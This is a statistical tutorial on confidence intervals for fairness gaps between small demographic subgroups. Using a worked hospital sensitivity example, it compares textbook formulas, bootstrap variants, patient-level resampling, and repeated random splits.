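# Confidence intervals for performance gaps between small demographic subgroups: repeated random splits and the bootstrap

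## What a performance gap is and where its uncertainty comes from

A performance gap is the difference between how well a predictive score works in one demographic group and how well it works in another. Hospitals, courts and universities use such scores to predict who will fall ill, reoffend or drop out, and auditors check whether the scores work worse for some groups. When one of the groups is small, chance alone can produce a large gap or hide a real one. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that reports usually give fairness measures as single numbers, even though these measures are "noisy estimates computed on finite samples". A confidence interval, a range of values around the estimate, is the usual way to express this uncertainty.

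### Scores, thresholds and gaps

A score is a number, often between 0 and 1, that a model or formula assigns to a person, with higher values for people who seem more likely to have the outcome. A threshold turns the score into a decision, and everyone who scores at or above it is flagged. A common default threshold is 0.5, but a hospital that worries about missed cases may prefer a lower one.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. The AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking.

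For any of these measures, the performance gap is $\Delta = \theta_A - \theta_B$, the value in group A minus the value in group B. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) points out that a positive gap in the false positive rate means the model performs worse for group A, while a positive gap in AUC means it performs better for group A.

A model can also show a gap on one measure and little or none on another. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, tested a chest X-ray model that labels images as free of disease. Its specificity (one minus the false positive rate) differed between racial groups by more than chance would readily explain, but its AUC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but applying the same threshold to every group produced a different balance of false positives and false negatives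 in each. Anyone reporting a gap therefore needs to name the measure and, if the measure depends on one, the threshold.

### Why small groups produce large gaps

Because of sampling noise, even a score that treats two groups identically will show some gap between them in almost any finite sample. Choi and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 students, 30% of whom had the outcome. They gave every student the same 10% chance of misclassification, so the true gap was zero. With only 10 students in the smaller group, the middle 90% of the simulated gaps in false positive rate still ran from −0.115 to 0.188. The range was this wide because only seven of the ten students lacked the outcome, so the group's false positive rate had to be a multiple of 1/7, and misclassifying one of them moved it by 14 percentage points.

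The uncertainty in a group's sensitivity therefore depends on how many of its members have the outcome, not on its total size, because sensitivity is calculated only from those members. If one person in ten has the outcome, a group of 400 supplies 40 people for its sensitivity and 360 for its false positive rate. An analyst who used 400 in the formula for sensitivity would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about three. AUC depends on both counts, and the smaller one contributes most of the uncertainty. Choi and colleagues also simulated a group of ten with a single positive case. The true AUC was 0.9 for everyone, but the measured AUC gap still ranged from −0.339 to 0.121.

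*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) calculates how much data a precise estimate can require. Suppose the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group has the outcome, and the true sensitivities are 0.95 and 0.90. To have a 95% chance of estimating that gap of 0.05 to within 0.01, an auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled cases. The total is so large because sensitivity is measured only on people with the outcome, and only 3,840 of the 96,000 are members of the smaller group who have it. Ji and colleagues also drew random test samples of 50 to 200 people from real data sets. Many of the estimated sensitivity gaps were two or three times the true one, and a fair number had the wrong sign.

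### A worked example

This report uses one invented example throughout. A hospital has a fixed score, meaning that someone set its rule before seeing the evaluation data and nobody refits it during the evaluation. In group A, 300 people have the outcome and the score flags 240 of them. In group B, 40 people have the outcome and the score flags 25. The sensitivities are 0.80 and 0.625, so the gap is 0.175.

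What the hospital wants to know is the gap this same score would show across the whole population from which these 340 people came. Statisticians call such a target quantity the estimand. The 0.175 is only an estimate of it. Suppose the true sensitivity in group B really is 0.625. A fresh sample of 40 people with the outcome would seldom contain exactly 25 flagged ones, and 22 or 28 would surprise nobody. The standard error measures this wobble. It is the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) that an estimate would have over many repeated samples of people from the same population. For a proportion $p$ among $n$ independently sampled people it is

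$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The calculation for the gap then runs as follows.

1. In group A, 0.80 × 0.20 / 300 = 0.00053. This is the variance, the square of the standard error, which is 0.023.
2. In group B, 0.625 × 0.375 / 40 = 0.00586, and the standard error is 0.077.
3. The groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add: 0.00053 + 0.00586 = 0.00639. The square root is 0.080, the standard error of the gap.
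4. In a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The textbook 95% interval is 0.175 ± 1.96 × 0.080, or 0.018 to 0.332.

About 92% of the variance comes from group B. Even if the hospital evaluated a million more people from group A, the standard error would only fall from 0.080 to 0.077.

Step 3 would be wrong for the more familiar problem of comparing two models on the same test set, because each person contributes to both numbers and the errors are correlated. Sutariya and Petersen stress the distinction because most of the literature on comparing performance deals with two models and one set of people, not one model and two groups.

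The "95%" describes the procedure. If many hospitals repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true gap. This share is called the coverage. A particular interval, such as 0.018 to 0.332, either contains the true gap or does not. For this reason, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the claim that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in a particular interval among the standard misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review from November 2026, found this misreading common even among people with long experience and substantial education. Coverage also depends on the assumptions behind the formula, and the bell-curve approximation can fail at small counts.

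The p-value, also computed from the gap and its standard error, is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true gap were zero and every other assumption held. Here the gap is 0.175 / 0.080 = 2.19 standard errors from zero. About 3% of values in a normal distribution are at least that far from the mean in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.03. Some software pools the two groups to compute the standard error, because a true gap of zero would mean that both have the same sensitivity, and this gives a p-value of 0.012. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is called "statistically significant", but this comparison is one of 20 in the hospital's audit.

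That verdict is unreliable. The interval includes gaps of 2 percentage points, which few people would act on, and gaps of 33 points, which would be alarming. If the score had flagged one more patient in group B (26 instead of 25), the interval would have run from −0.005 to 0.305, the p-value would have been 0.057, and the result would not have been significant.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

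Reports often give an interval for each group and leave the reader to see whether they overlap. In the example they do:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 300 | 40 |
| Flagged | 240 | 25 |
| Sensitivity | 0.800 | 0.625 |
| Standard error | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| 95% interval for the group alone | 0.755 to 0.845 | 0.475 to 0.775 |

The two intervals overlap from 0.755 to 0.775, but the interval for the gap itself excludes zero, so the overlap should not be read as "no difference".

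The two checks disagree because they combine the standard errors differently. The separate intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the standard errors, 1.96 × (0.023 + 0.077), which is 0.195. The interval on the difference uses the square root of the sum of their squares, which is always smaller than their sum. Here it is 0.080, so the interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds 1.96 × 0.080, which is 0.157. The overlap check is stricter because it allows for both groups being at the ends of their intervals at once, in opposite directions, which is less likely than the 95% level needs to cover. The observed gap of 0.175 lies between the two cut-offs, so the separate intervals overlap even though the interval on the difference excludes zero.

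Greenland and colleagues give a case with almost the same proportions, in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap although the p-value for the difference is 0.03. They explain that if two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, and if one interval contains the other group's estimate, it is not. In other cases, a reader cannot tell by looking at the intervals. The habit of treating overlap as a sign of no significant difference persists, and Fisher (2026) still warns against it in *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, an editorial for a journal's authors and reviewers.

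One proposed fix is to draw shorter intervals. In the 2013 simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, pairs of 95% intervals from identical populations overlapped about 99.5% of the time in a typical setting. Waiting for the intervals to separate is therefore roughly a 0.5% test, not a 5% one. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to a 5% test, and Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) drew 83.4% intervals for the same reason in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. But that level is right only when the two standard errors are equal, and they are not when a small minority group is compared with a large majority. With the standard errors of the hospital example, the 83.4% rule would give a false alarm about 8% of the time. Longjohn and colleagues call intervals on the differences the more appropriate method, and for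 two groups it takes one extra line of arithmetic.

### Three sources of variation

So far the score has stayed the same and only the people have changed. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the auditor wants to know. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two products to explain the difference between evaluating a classifier and evaluating a learning procedure. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one classifier into it, so buyers want to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells a junk-mail filter ships a learning procedure that builds a new classifier from each user's mail, so buyers need to know how well the procedure does on average and how much the results vary.

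Three kinds of variation can move a measured gap:

- **The people evaluated.** Another sample of patients would give other counts.
- **The people used for training.** A model fitted to another sample would make different predictions, sometimes very different ones. Dietterich noted that adding or deleting a few training cases can change a decision tree a great deal.
- **Arbitrary choices.** Someone, or a random number generator, decides which people go into the training part and which into the test part, and many training methods use random numbers of their own. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) separates the "data seed", which fixes the split, from the model seed.

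When a score is fixed, the uncertainty in its performance gap comes only from which people are evaluated. Training data and random seeds may have shaped the score, but they no longer vary, so it makes no difference to the interval whether the rule came from a neural network or an interview with an expert. When the analyst instead retrains the model on each training portion of the data, the people evaluated, the training data and the random seeds all contribute variation. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) compare the two cases in *From Fragile to Certified*. In one procedure, they drew 1,000 people and trained a new model, and repeated this 10,000 times. In the other, they trained one model and measured it repeatedly on fresh draws of 1,000 people. The first procedure shows how fairness values vary across retrained models, and the second shows how they vary for a single model across samples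 of people.

How much uncertainty training adds varies from case to case. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five deep-learning tasks. Redrawing the data caused the most variance in overall performance, and a network's random starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Redrawing changed the training and test cases together, but on the three classification tasks the spread predicted by the simple formula for a proportion was close to the observed spread, which suggests that the limited test set accounted for most of it.

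Gaps between groups seem more sensitive to randomness in training than overall performance is. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) kept the data split fixed and trained 50 networks that differed only in their random numbers. Overall performance stayed within a fairly narrow range, but the gap between women and men varied widely. Most of this variation came from the order in which the networks saw the training examples, and Ganesh and colleagues traced it to unstable predictions for under-represented groups.

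*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares the two kinds of uncertainty directly in speech recognition. The study fine-tuned one system six times with different seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate spanned 4.68 percentage points across the six runs. The 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the finite sample of recordings, was 1.76 points wide. The spread across seeds was thus 2.7 times the width of the interval, but this ratio depends on the training data, since training on more, and more varied, speech weakened the effect of the seed without removing it. A separate test on accents enlarged the evaluation set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, while the standard deviation across seeds fell only from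 1.273 to 1.219.

More evaluation data therefore cannot make up for variation in training. The hospital's interval of 0.018 to 0.332 applies to the performance gap of its current score. If the hospital refits the score every year, that interval is probably too narrow for the gap of next year's version.

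## Bootstrap intervals for a fixed score

The hospital's interval of 0.018 to 0.332 came from a formula for proportions. Formulas for other measures, such as AUC or a ratio of two rates, are harder to derive. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the formula with computation. Ideally, an auditor would repeat the whole study on thousands of fresh samples of patients and measure how much the gap varied. The bootstrap approximates this by drawing the new samples from the patients already in the study.

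### The procedure

1. Make a table with one row per person, containing that person's score, outcome and group. Keep each row whole.
2. Draw rows at random with replacement until the new table (a resample) is as long as the original. Some people will appear two or three times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Compute the measure for group A and for group B in the resample, and subtract. The result is one replicate of the gap, written $\Delta^*$.
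4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the replicates as the standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the replicates give the simplest 95% interval.

Each patient's flag stays the same in every resample, and only the mix of patients changes. The subtraction belongs in step 3, because separate intervals for the two groups would bring back the overlap problem.

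In the hospital example, one resample might contain 243 flagged patients out of 300 in group A and 22 out of 40 in group B, a gap of 0.26. The next might contain 236 and 27, a gap of 0.11. If every resample has exactly 300 and 40 people with the outcome, the number flagged in group B varies like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a coin that lands heads 62.5% of the time. The formula for a proportion therefore applies to group B, and likewise to group A, so the standard deviation of the gap is again 0.080. The standard deviation across 2,000 replicates would normally be within about 3% of that value. The bootstrap is therefore unnecessary for the standard error of a gap in sensitivity, but comparing its result with the formula lets an auditor check the code before using it for measures without a convenient formula.

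### What the interval describes

Like the textbook interval, a bootstrap interval holds the score and threshold fixed and applies only to the population that the evaluated people represent.

In *Fairness Theatre*, a study of a college early-warning system, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts at enrolment whether a student will complete a programme, and tested it on 42,138 records from a public college in Ontario. They drew 5,000 stratified bootstrap replicates and held the model and all its settings fixed. Their positive class is "predicted successful", so sensitivity is the share of successful students whom the model predicted to succeed. Sensitivity was 0.931 for women and 0.876 for men. It was 0.667, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.88, for the 42 students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with those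 who had not answered.

The published rates imply that only 18 of the 42 students succeeded and that the model identified 12 of them. The textbook formula for 12 out of 18 gives 0.45 to 0.88, almost the same interval. The other 42,096 records do not narrow it. The formula also gives intervals of about 0.05 to 0.48 for the gap with women and −0.01 to 0.43 for the gap with men. The data therefore support a gap with women, though its size is very uncertain, but do not settle whether there is a gap with men.

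These intervals apply to the researchers' own model, which they built to stand in for a vendor's system they could not inspect. They also apply only to students like those who enrolled between 2008 and 2023. Canada capped student visas in 2024, and resampling older records cannot show how the model would perform on students who enrolled afterwards.

Missing data limit the population in the same way. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited two models that predict death within a year. Stanford's hospitals were considering using them to choose patients for advance care planning, conversations about the care a patient wants near the end of life. In two of the three settings, the researchers lost 25% to 27% of the labelled cases for one model and 44% to 45% for the other when they linked the labels to predictions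 and patient records. A bootstrap of the remaining cases treats them as a random sample. If the lost patients differed from the rest, the intervals are centred on the wrong value, and running more replicates will not correct the error.

On the standard interpretation, the 95% is the interval's coverage of the gap in the population, and it holds only if the sample is representative and large enough for the method to work. *Confidence Interval Estimation*, a page in the user guide for the widely used Python fairness library Fairlearn, describes this incorrectly. It recommends the wording "95% likelihood that the metric of our sample lies between", but the hospital already knows the gap in its sample, so a 95% likelihood can't apply to it. The page is right to advise against "95% likelihood that the metric lies between", which is the misreading that Greenland and colleagues warned about.

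The guide also says that a fairness analysis should cover only the width of the intervals and whether more data is needed. That is too restrictive, because the library can bootstrap the difference between groups directly. But its difference function returns the largest group value minus the smallest, so the result is never negative. An auditor who wants to know whether an interval excludes zero should bootstrap the signed gap, group A's value minus group B's.

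### From replicates to an interval

Taking two percentiles of the replicates is only one way to form an interval. In the formulas below, $\hat\Delta$ is the observed gap and $\Delta^*_{q}$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the replicates fall.

**Percentile.** The interval is the middle 95% of the replicates:

$$[\Delta^*_{0.025},\ \Delta^*_{0.975}]$$

It can never leave the range of possible values, because every replicate is itself a possible value.

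**Basic.** This method, which some authors call the empirical bootstrap, assumes that the observed gap misses the true gap in the way that replicates miss the observed gap. If replicates sometimes land 0.16 above the observed gap, the observed gap may be 0.16 above the true one, so the upper tail of the replicates sets the lower limit:

$$[2\hat\Delta - \Delta^*_{0.975},\ \ 2\hat\Delta - \Delta^*_{0.025}]$$

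**Bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa).** This method also reads off two percentiles of the replicates, but adjusts which two. The bias correction $z_0$ is the normal quantile of the share of replicates below the observed gap, with ties counted as half. It is zero if exactly half lie below. The acceleration $a$ reflects how the standard error changes as the true gap changes. To find it, the analyst leaves out each person in turn, recomputes the gap as $\Delta_{(i)}$, and takes the average $\bar\Delta$ of those values:

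$$a = \frac{\sum_i (\bar\Delta - \Delta_{(i)})^3}{6\left[\sum_i (\bar\Delta - \Delta_{(i)})^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the lower limit is the replicate at the share

$$\alpha_1 = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a(z_0 - 1.96)}\right)$$

and the upper limit uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. When $z_0$ and $a$ are both zero, the result is the percentile interval.

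**Studentized.** Each resample yields its own standard error as well as its own gap, and the analyst computes $t^* = (\Delta^* - \hat\Delta)/SE^*$. The percentiles of $t^*$ then replace ±1.96 in the textbook interval:

$$[\hat\Delta - t^*_{0.975}\,SE,\ \ \hat\Delta - t^*_{0.025}\,SE]$$

For sensitivity, the analyst can calculate $SE^*$ from the formula. For a measure that has no standard error formula, the analyst needs a second bootstrap inside every resample, which multiplies the computing time.

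For the hospital's data, with a very large number of replicates, the methods give the following results:

| Method | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 0.018 to 0.332 |
| Percentile | 0.021 to 0.334 |
| Basic | 0.016 to 0.329 |
| BCa | 0.026 to 0.340 |
| Studentized | 0.020 to 0.349 |

No bootstrap limit differs from the textbook limit by more than two percentage points, because the replicates are nearly symmetric. In theory, BCa and studentized intervals are more accurate in each tail as samples grow, and this advantage matters most when the replicates are skewed.

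With ten cases instead of 40, the choice of bootstrap interval can change a finding. Lu and colleagues used the basic method with 1,000 resamples. In primary care, where they had 338 patients, the outcome was the clinician saying they would not be surprised if the patient died within two years. The model flagged 25 of the 68 patients with that outcome, a sensitivity of 0.37 with an interval of 0.26 to 0.49. Among patients in their sixties, it flagged one of the ten with that outcome, a sensitivity of 0.10 with an interval of −0.13 to 0.20. Sensitivity cannot be negative, but the lower limit is below zero because the basic method reflects the replicates around the estimate. Undoing the reflection gives a percentile interval of 0 to 0.33.

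Lu and colleagues called a subgroup's sensitivity significantly lower when its interval did not overlap the overall one. By that rule, patients in their sixties had significantly lower sensitivity. Percentile intervals would have been 0 to 0.33 for this group and about 0.25 to 0.48 overall, which overlap, so the difference would not have been significant. The difference for patients in their seventies, of whom the model flagged one in 15, would still have been significant. A report should therefore name the bootstrap variant it used. No variant gives a useful interval for a group in which the score flagged everyone or no one, because every replicate is then identical and the interval has no width.

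### Which numbers to hold constant

Drawing from the whole table lets the size of each group vary between resamples. Fairlearn's guide has an example with 18 people, seven of them in one group. Across the middle two-thirds of the resamples, that group had between five and nine people.

A stratified bootstrap prevents this by drawing separately within each stratum. For the hospital, it would always draw 300 people with the outcome from group A and 40 from group B. Without stratification, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.081 instead of 0.080, so the choice hardly matters there. It matters more when a group has very few cases. If a group in a large data set has only one person with the outcome, about 37% of unstratified resamples will miss that person, and the group's sensitivity will be undefined in those resamples. Lu and colleagues dropped these resamples, so their interval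 reflects only those in which sensitivity could be calculated.

Fixing the number of people with and without the outcome in each group suits sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUC, because these measures don't depend on how common the outcome is. It does not suit measures that do, such as the overall flagging rate. Suppose group B has 400 people, and the score flags 25 of the 40 with the outcome and 36 of the 360 without it. The overall flagging rate is 15.3%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A bootstrap that always draws 40 people with the outcome would give a standard error of 1.6 points, because it leaves out the chance variation in that number.

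*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) audits credit-scoring models on survey data from four East African countries, using a bootstrap stratified by outcome and group. Those strata are appropriate for the paper's gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. The paper also uses them for the ratio of two groups' rates of positive predictions, and those intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Stratifying by group alone would have avoided this problem.

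### Two scores on the same people, and a group against the whole

An auditor who compares two scores on the same people should evaluate both scores on the same rows in each resample, which is called pairing. If a resample contains many people who are hard to classify, both scores do worse on it, and most of the effect cancels in the difference.

Kanziga and colleagues compared a plain logistic regression with a hybrid that adds a machine-learned correction to it. On the same 4,705 test respondents, the AUCs were 0.854 and 0.869. The paired bootstrap gave an interval of 0.011 to 0.020 for the difference of 0.015. If they had tested each model on a separate group of 4,705 people, the interval would have been about −0.011 to 0.041 by a standard approximation, nearly six times as wide. A hospital checking whether a new score has a smaller gap than its old one should also use the paired bootstrap,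 computing the gap under both scores in each resample and recording the difference between the two gaps.

Comparing a group with an overall figure raises a related problem, because the overall figure includes the group. In the inpatient oncology part of their audit, Lu and colleagues found that one model flagged 28 of 105 positive cases overall (0.267) but only 2 of 22 among Hispanic or Latino patients with race recorded as "Other" (0.091). They compared the intervals for these two rates as if no patient counted toward both. The rates differ by 0.176, but the model flagged 26 of the 83 cases outside the group (0.313), so the gap between the group and everyone else is 0.222.

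The two differences are linked. If the group supplies a share $w$ of the relevant cases, then

$$\theta_{\text{overall}} - \theta_{\text{group}} = (1-w)(\theta_{\text{rest}} - \theta_{\text{group}})$$

With $w$ = 22/105, $1 - w$ is 0.79, so the group's gap with the overall figure is 0.79 × 0.222 = 0.176. This gap understates the group's gap with everyone else, and the understatement grows with the size of the group. The standard error shrinks by the same factor, to 0.063. Treating the group and overall figures as independent gives 0.075, which is too large because the group's members count in both. A bootstrap that computes both figures in the same resample accounts for this overlap automatically.

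Comparing the group with everyone outside it is usually clearer. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark of models that predict diagnoses and hospital outcomes. This comparison is also the better choice for AUC. The equation above does not hold for AUC, since the overall AUC also compares people in the group with people outside it.

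### How many replicates

The limits of a bootstrap interval are themselves slightly random, because another run would draw other resamples. For roughly normal replicates with standard deviation $\sigma$, the random error in each 95% percentile limit has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{2.67\,\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $R$ is the number of replicates. The table applies this to the hospital's gap, where $\sigma$ is 0.080.

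| Replicates | Typical random error in each limit | Used or suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | Fairlearn; Jeanselme and colleagues |
| 500 | 0.010 | Kanziga and colleagues, for group measures |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | Lu and colleagues |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | Kanziga and colleagues, for AUC differences |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | McConvey and colleagues |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | |

Fairlearn's guide says that around 100 resamples can give reasonable estimates. That is enough for a standard error, with a typical error of 7%, but too few for a 95% interval, because the 2.5th percentile depends on the three or four smallest replicates. The hospital's lower limit is only 0.021, so an unlucky set of 100 resamples could put it below zero and change the conclusion.

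Even with 5,000 replicates, an interval's limits vary slightly from one bootstrap run to another. McConvey and colleagues also tested adjusted versions of their model, and several of these again identified 12 of the 18 successful students of unknown gender. Their intervals should have been identical, but one lower limit was 0.43 and others were 0.44, a difference too small to matter. With a fixed score, each replicate requires only counting, so 5,000 or 10,000 replicates is a sensible default for an ordinary 95% interval. A correction for many comparisons requires more replicates because it uses percentiles further out in the tails.

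More replicates reduce only this computational noise. They don't narrow the interval, because its width depends on the number of people. For the same reason, a significance test that treats the replicates as independent observations is invalid.

### Several records from one patient

The procedure so far assumes one row per person. Hospital data often contain several rows for the same patient, one for each admission or prediction, and these rows tend to be similar. A score that misses a patient in March will probably miss the same patient in June. Drawing the rows separately treats them as independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

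The remedy is to resample patients:

1. List the distinct patients in each group.
2. Draw patients with replacement, as many as the group has.
3. Include every record of each patient drawn. If a patient comes up twice, include all of that patient's records twice.
4. Compute the gap from these records, and repeat.

The number of records will vary between resamples, as it should. Stratifying by outcome may no longer be possible, because one patient can have some records with the outcome and others without it.

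The effect can be large. Suppose the 40 cases in the hospital's group B came from 20 patients with two admissions each, and the correlation between the score's successes on a patient's two admissions was 0.5. With $m$ records per patient and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, here 1.5. The standard error for group B rises from 0.077 to 0.094, and the interval for the gap becomes −0.014 to 0.364, which now includes zero even though the counts and the gap are unchanged.

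Jeanselme and colleagues chose to resample records rather than patients because the models they tested are meant to make repeated predictions for the same patient. They acknowledged that their intervals may understate the uncertainty for new patients. Repeated use does not by itself justify the choice, because a hospital may score each patient every day and still want to know how the score will perform on next year's patients. Resampling records captures only the uncertainty about further predictions for patients already in the data. An audit of a demographic gap nearly always concerns people beyond those in the data set, so patients are the right unit to resample.

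In the audit by Lu and colleagues, some oncology patients appeared more than once because they returned to hospital, and some general medical patients because they stayed a long time. The researchers describe resampling the data set but mention no step that kept each patient's records together, so their intervals are probably too narrow. The oncology labels were also dependent on one another because two physicians supplied all of them, by judging which of their patients might die within a year. If the physicians were unusually pessimistic, that would affect every oncology record. Resampling patients cannot show how the results would change with other physicians, and two physicians are too few to resample.

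### When the score is not really fixed

A score counts as fixed only if the evaluation data were not used to choose its threshold, calibrate it, or select it from several candidates. Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 30% of people who score 0.3 have the outcome.

Lu and colleagues met this condition for one of their models by using its vendor's preset thresholds of 0.15 and 0.45. McConvey and colleagues trained their model on 84,274 records, used another 42,138 for calibration and for every setting of the adjusted versions, and evaluated the results on the remaining 42,138. Because they used the last set only for evaluation, they were correct to keep the settings fixed while resampling it.

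Suppose instead that the hospital used the evaluation data to pick its threshold, choosing the highest one that flags at least 80% of all patients with the outcome. Another sample would have led to a slightly different threshold. For the interval to include this variation, the hospital must pick the threshold again in each resample by the same rule and compute the gap at that threshold.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, give the same rule for calibration. A calibration learned on a separate data set is part of the fixed system and stays unchanged, but the analyst must refit one learned on the test data in every resample. They also warn that if the analyst uses cross-validation, fitting the calibration on some parts of the data and applying it to the part left out, all copies of a person in a resample must go in the same part. Otherwise the calibration would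 be tested on people used to fit it.

Repeating the step accounts for its variability, but it does not remove the advantage of tuning and testing on the same people. If the hospital sets a separate threshold for each group so that both sensitivities equal 0.80, the measured gap is close to zero by construction. If every resample resets both thresholds, every replicate is close to zero too, and the interval is misleadingly narrow. The gap would be different on new patients, because a threshold that flags exactly 32 of 40 cases typically has a true sensitivity about six percentage points away from 0.80.

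The clean solution is to choose thresholds on one set of patients and measure the gap on another. If there are too few patients for that, an alternative is to choose the thresholds on the patients drawn in each resample and measure the gap on those left out. That would leave about 15 of group B's 40 cases for measuring sensitivity. The interval would also describe the procedure for choosing thresholds, not the thresholds now in use.

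## What repeated random splits measure when the score is fixed

The other common way to put an interval around a gap is to split the people in the data at random into a training part and a test part, many times over. For each split, an analyst fits a model on the training part and measures its performance on the test part. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, call this Monte Carlo cross-validation and note that the Python library scikit-learn offers it as ShuffleSplit.

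Repeated random splitting suits learning algorithms, which produce a new model from each training part. A fixed score needs no training, so the training part goes unused, and each test part is only a random subset of the patients the hospital has already evaluated. The splits still produce a spread of gaps, but that spread is not the standard error.

### Two intervals from the same splits

Suppose the hospital's analyst chooses a test fraction $f$ of 0.2.

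1. Draw 60 of the 300 people with the outcome in group A and 8 of the 40 in group B, without replacement.
2. Compute the gap in sensitivity among the people drawn.
3. Put everyone back and repeat, until there are $J$ gaps.
4. Report either the middle 95% of the $J$ gaps, or their mean plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{J}$.

Stratifying the splits this way simplifies the arithmetic. Without stratification, the number of group B cases in a test part would usually be between 3 and 13, and the gaps would vary slightly more.

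The two options in step 4 give very different intervals. Over many splits, the middle 95% of the gaps runs from about −0.13 to 0.49. With 100 splits, the interval around the mean runs from about 0.144 to 0.206. The textbook interval for the same data was 0.018 to 0.332. An analyst using the first option would conclude that the data are compatible with a substantial gap in either direction, while one using the second would conclude that the gap is almost eleven standard errors from zero.

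The second option has some textbook support. Raschka (2018), in the widely used guide *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, recommends repeating the split many times and computing a confidence interval on the mean, rather than using a normal approximation from one split. The guide is about models that the analyst refits on each split. When the score is fixed, computing the interval with the usual formula for the standard error of a mean makes it far too narrow.

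### How the spread depends on the test fraction

The theory of sampling without replacement gives the spread across splits for a measure that is an average, such as sensitivity. For one group with $n$ relevant people, $SE^2$ is the variance of the group's full-sample value.

1. A test part contains $fn$ people. If the analyst drew them with replacement, the variance of their average would be $SE^2/f$, because it is inversely proportional to the number of people.
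2. Drawing without replacement reduces the variance by a factor of $1-f$. If the test part contained everyone, for example, every split would give the same value and the variance would be zero.
3. The variance across splits is therefore

$$\text{Var}_{\text{splits}} = SE^2 \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

4. Both groups have the same $f$, so the same factor applies to each group's variance and to their sum, which is the variance of the gap.

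The exact version has $n-1$ where the formula for a proportion has $n$, which changes the spread by about 1% here.

With a test fraction of $f$ = 0.2, the factor is 4, so the standard deviation across splits is 0.16, twice the true standard error of 0.080. The table gives the result for other test fractions. The last column shows how often the range spanning the middle 95% of the gaps would contain the true gap, by the normal approximation.

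| Test fraction | Group B cases in each test part | Spread across splits | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.240 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.160 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.122 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.080 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 32 | 0.040 | 67% |

Every row uses the same data and the same score. Only a setting in the code differs, and it changes the width of the interval by a factor of six. An analyst who reports the middle 95% of splits at the common setting of 0.2 will miss many real gaps, because the observed gap must be almost four standard errors from zero before the interval excludes zero.

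At $f$ = 0.5, the spread across splits happens to match the standard error of the full-sample gap, $SE$. Each half of the data is an independent sample of half the people, so its gap has variance $2\,SE^2$, and the difference between the two halves' gaps has variance $4\,SE^2$. The full-sample gap lies midway between the two, so each half's gap differs from it by half that difference, which has variance $SE^2$. The bootstrap gives the same spread without requiring a choice of test fraction.

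### Why more splits make the second interval shrink

Dividing a standard deviation by $\sqrt{J}$ is correct for the mean of $J$ independent measurements, but the splits are not independent measurements of the population because they all reuse the same 340 people. As $J$ grows, their mean converges to 0.175, the gap in the full sample. The formula measures only how precisely the splits approximate that number, which can be calculated exactly in a single pass through the data.

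| Splits | Standard deviation / $\sqrt{J}$ | Typical "95%" interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.076 to 0.274 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.144 to 0.206 | 30% |
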